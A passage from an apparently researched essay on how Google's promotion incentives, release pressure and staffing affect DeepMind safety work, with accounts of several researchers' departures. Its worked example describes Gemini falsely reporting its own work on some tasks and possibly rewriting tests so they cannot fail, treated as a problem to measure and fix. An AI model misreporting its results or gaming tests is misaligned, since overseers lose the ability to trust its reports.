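| 1–2 | The engineer finds a few false reports in old records | A memo |
| 3–6 | The engineer writes a test with 500 tasks, and Gemini makes false reports on 40 of them (8%) | A measured problem, a reusable test and perhaps a paper |
| 7–10 | The engineer trains a trial copy of Gemini on 5,000 examples of honest reports, and false reports fall to 10 (2%) | A strong result on a model that nobody uses |
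| 11–14 | The trial copy starts to doubt work that it did correctly, and its coding score drops, so Gemini's leaders reject the change | The same result and a rejection |
| 15–18 | The engineer cuts the examples to 1,500, which restores the coding score but leaves 15 false reports (3%) | A fix that is ready to use |
| 19–24 | The fix goes into the next Gemini model with many other changes | A release date and a fall from 8% to 3% in a real product |

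By week 24, the engineer has a good case for promotion, much better than the one Lynch had after two years on his pipeline, because the engineer measured the problem before trying to fix it. The documented share is probably at least as high as for an ordinary product feature.

But most of the work between weeks 11 and 18 is hard to see in the final numbers. The engineer spent those eight weeks making the main result slightly worse, from 2% to 3%, so that the rest of Gemini would work properly. That was the engineer's most useful work for Google's customers. Someone who stopped in week 10 and wrote a paper would have a more impressive number and eight more weeks for the next paper.

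The release date is a bigger risk because the engineer doesn't control it. If the model's release slips by two months, the engineer goes into the promotion round with a finished but unreleased fix. Lynch's two months on a machine-learning project counted for nothing for much the same reason.

The engineer also has to maintain the fix, because training the next model could bring the false reports back. Somebody has to run the test again and perhaps rewrite the examples. If the reports stay rare, this work produces almost no visible change, even if it took as much skill as the original fix.

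A filter might have been quicker to build. It could compare each claim about a test with a log of the commands Gemini ran and flag any mismatches. It would miss subtler cheating, such as Gemini rewriting a test so that it can't fail. An engineer who chose the filter to help their performance review might still be making the right choice, since a partial fix this month can be better than a full one that might never be finished.

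The incentive to write papers could be strong. If, for illustration, a paper has an 80% chance of coming out before the next promotion round, a change to Gemini has a 40% chance of landing, and a committee would value both equally, then the paper's expected credit is twice that of the change. An engineer who cared only about promotion would write the paper.

The committee could correct this by counting a landed change as two papers, or by giving some credit for a good attempt that failed. If the engineer's manager persuades the committee to give half credit for failure, the expected credit for the change rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, which nearly closes the gap. It therefore matters a lot for this kind of work that the manager knows why an attempt failed.

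### Time and staff for releases

Gemini's release schedule could take time from safety work even if the review system treated that work perfectly. In May 2026, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it in June. Google missed that date and two others, and still hadn't released the model by early August. One engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said people were burning out. Another said that when something is going badly, Google usually responds with "a huge reorg, a reallocation of compute and priorities".

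The engineers Nolan spoke to weren't describing the safety teams, so the likely effects on those teams have to be inferred. Managers trying to finish a late model have less patience for a safety change that might upset one of its other 100 requirements. They may also want to borrow people. The Financial Times reported in July that DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers behind AlphaFold2, its system for predicting protein shapes, over the previous year, with some going to projects related to Gemini. If Google was willing to move a team whose work won a Nobel Prize, it could move safety researchers too, though there is no public evidence that it has.

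Shah said that companies want to release a finished model as soon as they can, so any test that staff must complete before release has to be quick. He said his team can ask for more time, but only up to a point.

Partly for this reason, Shah prefers not to tie tests for dangerous capabilities to each release. The team sets its warning thresholds well below the level that would be dangerous, so it can rely on a test done a month earlier or on the previous model. This gives evaluators more time to work carefully. The approach depends on Shah being right that models improve gradually, without sudden jumps between tests.

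The team has also taken on more routine duties. In late 2025, it was hiring an engineer to run its dangerous-capability tests and write the accompanying safety reports. In 2026, it told job applicants that more ongoing responsibilities had left it less free to fit roles around talented people. These duties resemble toil, since the tenth safety report takes as much work as the first but shows less that is new. Google limits such work for its reliability engineers, but nobody has said whether it does the same for safety staff.

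If Google's old habit of rewarding launches over maintenance has reached the safety team at all, the people working on the company's safety framework are probably the most exposed, because they have the most recurring work and the least say over it. The framework sets out what the company tests for and how it responds. In early 2025, most of Shah's staff could choose their own projects if they could persuade him that the work would plausibly reduce risk and could find enough colleagues to join in. People working on the framework had more of their tasks assigned.

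A shortage of staff made this harder. Shah said in early 2025 that his team needed more people much more than it needed more computing power. At the end of that year, he said the team was hiring quite a bit less than Anthropic and OpenAI. By 2026, it was advertising several jobs again.

### Evidence that the comparison is wrong

For most of Shah's team at DeepMind, safety is the whole job. Lynch's work on fixing the pipeline competed with projects that would have looked better to a promotion committee, and the former Google employee whose managers discouraged fairness work had a different main job. Shah's team is closer to the split between jobs that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended.

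Safety researchers can still favour the safety work that is easiest to show, but nobody on the team has to give up safety work to get promoted.

The team also told applicants in 2026 that there was "significant leadership support" for its work. Teams that are hiring tend to speak well of their employer, and it is unclear whether the team wrote this before or after Hassabis stepped back. Shah's better argument is that DeepMind paid for expensive researchers and computing power for years when, as he told Wiblin, it "didn't need to have" a safety team.

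Two careers also count against the idea that safety work is a dead end. Nanda was leading a team at 26, without a PhD or previous management experience. Dragan went from running safety to helping lead a central part of Gemini's development. Neither case shows how a committee judged a promotion, and both people are unusually successful. The career of a more ordinary researcher who spent three years running evaluations would be better evidence, but such researchers seldom get interviewed.

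Safety staff have some power over launches too. Shah says that before any launch, DeepMind tests whether a model will do things like help someone write a suicide note or encourage violence, and "if the numbers are sufficiently bad, we won't launch that model". He didn't give an example of a model that the tests had stopped. Google (2026) also says that experts review its AI launches against its standards. In 2023, employees told Bloomberg that most ethics reviews were voluntary, so these reviews are an improvement if Google applies them consistently, and compulsory reviews at least give reviewers a record of their work.

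Warnings about more speculative dangers work differently, because Shah's team can only advise. If he thinks something is wrong with a model, he tells Dragan, who can recommend against launching it if she agrees. Pichai can overrule them both. Shah doesn't see this as a weakness, because he thinks his job is to give decision-makers the right information and that it is unhealthy for a safety team to think of itself as the company's opponent.

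This view could make the work easier to review. If a researcher's job is to provide good information, a manager can judge whether the information was accurate, clear and early enough to use, whatever executives then did with it. A researcher whose job was to stop bad launches would have much less to show in a year when every launch went ahead.

### Why some safety staff left

Several safety and security researchers have left DeepMind and explained why in public. Promotion isn't among their main reasons.

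Carlini left in March 2025 because DeepMind's leaders didn't support open publication of security research, and joined Anthropic, which had different publishing rules. In an essay about leaving, Carlini called colleagues and day-to-day managers "fantastic" and didn't mention ratings or promotion. The dispute over papers could have affected Carlini's reviews, but Carlini described it as an obstacle to doing the research.

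Alex Turner, a research scientist who had spent more than two years on the safety team, resigned in June 2026 over Google's contract with the Pentagon. Turner had spent months trying to prevent the contract. Signed in April, it allows the military to use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) says that it didn't rule out autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

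The campaign included a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, which about 250 staff signed in roughly a day, and a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, and Turner says it went no further before Google signed the deal. Turner campaigned as a worried employee, not as part of the job, so the episode is weak evidence of how Google reviews safety work. It does show how much effort someone can put into advice without changing a decision. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several other employees also said publicly that they had resigned over the contract.

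Two more safety researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, announced their departures in September 2026. According to *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Chughtai thought that AI was improving faster than anyone's ability to make it safe, and wanted to help more people work on the problem. Engels had left a PhD early to join Nanda's group. He enjoyed his work at DeepMind, but he thought the danger was so great that he turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI and chose to join METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

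Engels is probably the clearest case of someone who wasn't thinking mainly about pay or rank. If many of his former colleagues are like him, promotion rules will affect their choice of work less than the simple models predict. The team tries to hire such people and tells applicants it wants them to share its view of the risks.

These explanations are biased by who chooses to give one. Someone who resigns after a committee turns them down for L6 has more reason to keep quiet than someone who resigns over weapons or human extinction, especially if they are looking for another job. The statements are decent evidence of why these four people left, but promotions may still have mattered to others. Google could learn more by comparing promotion rates for people on the safety teams and people on Gemini who started at the same level.
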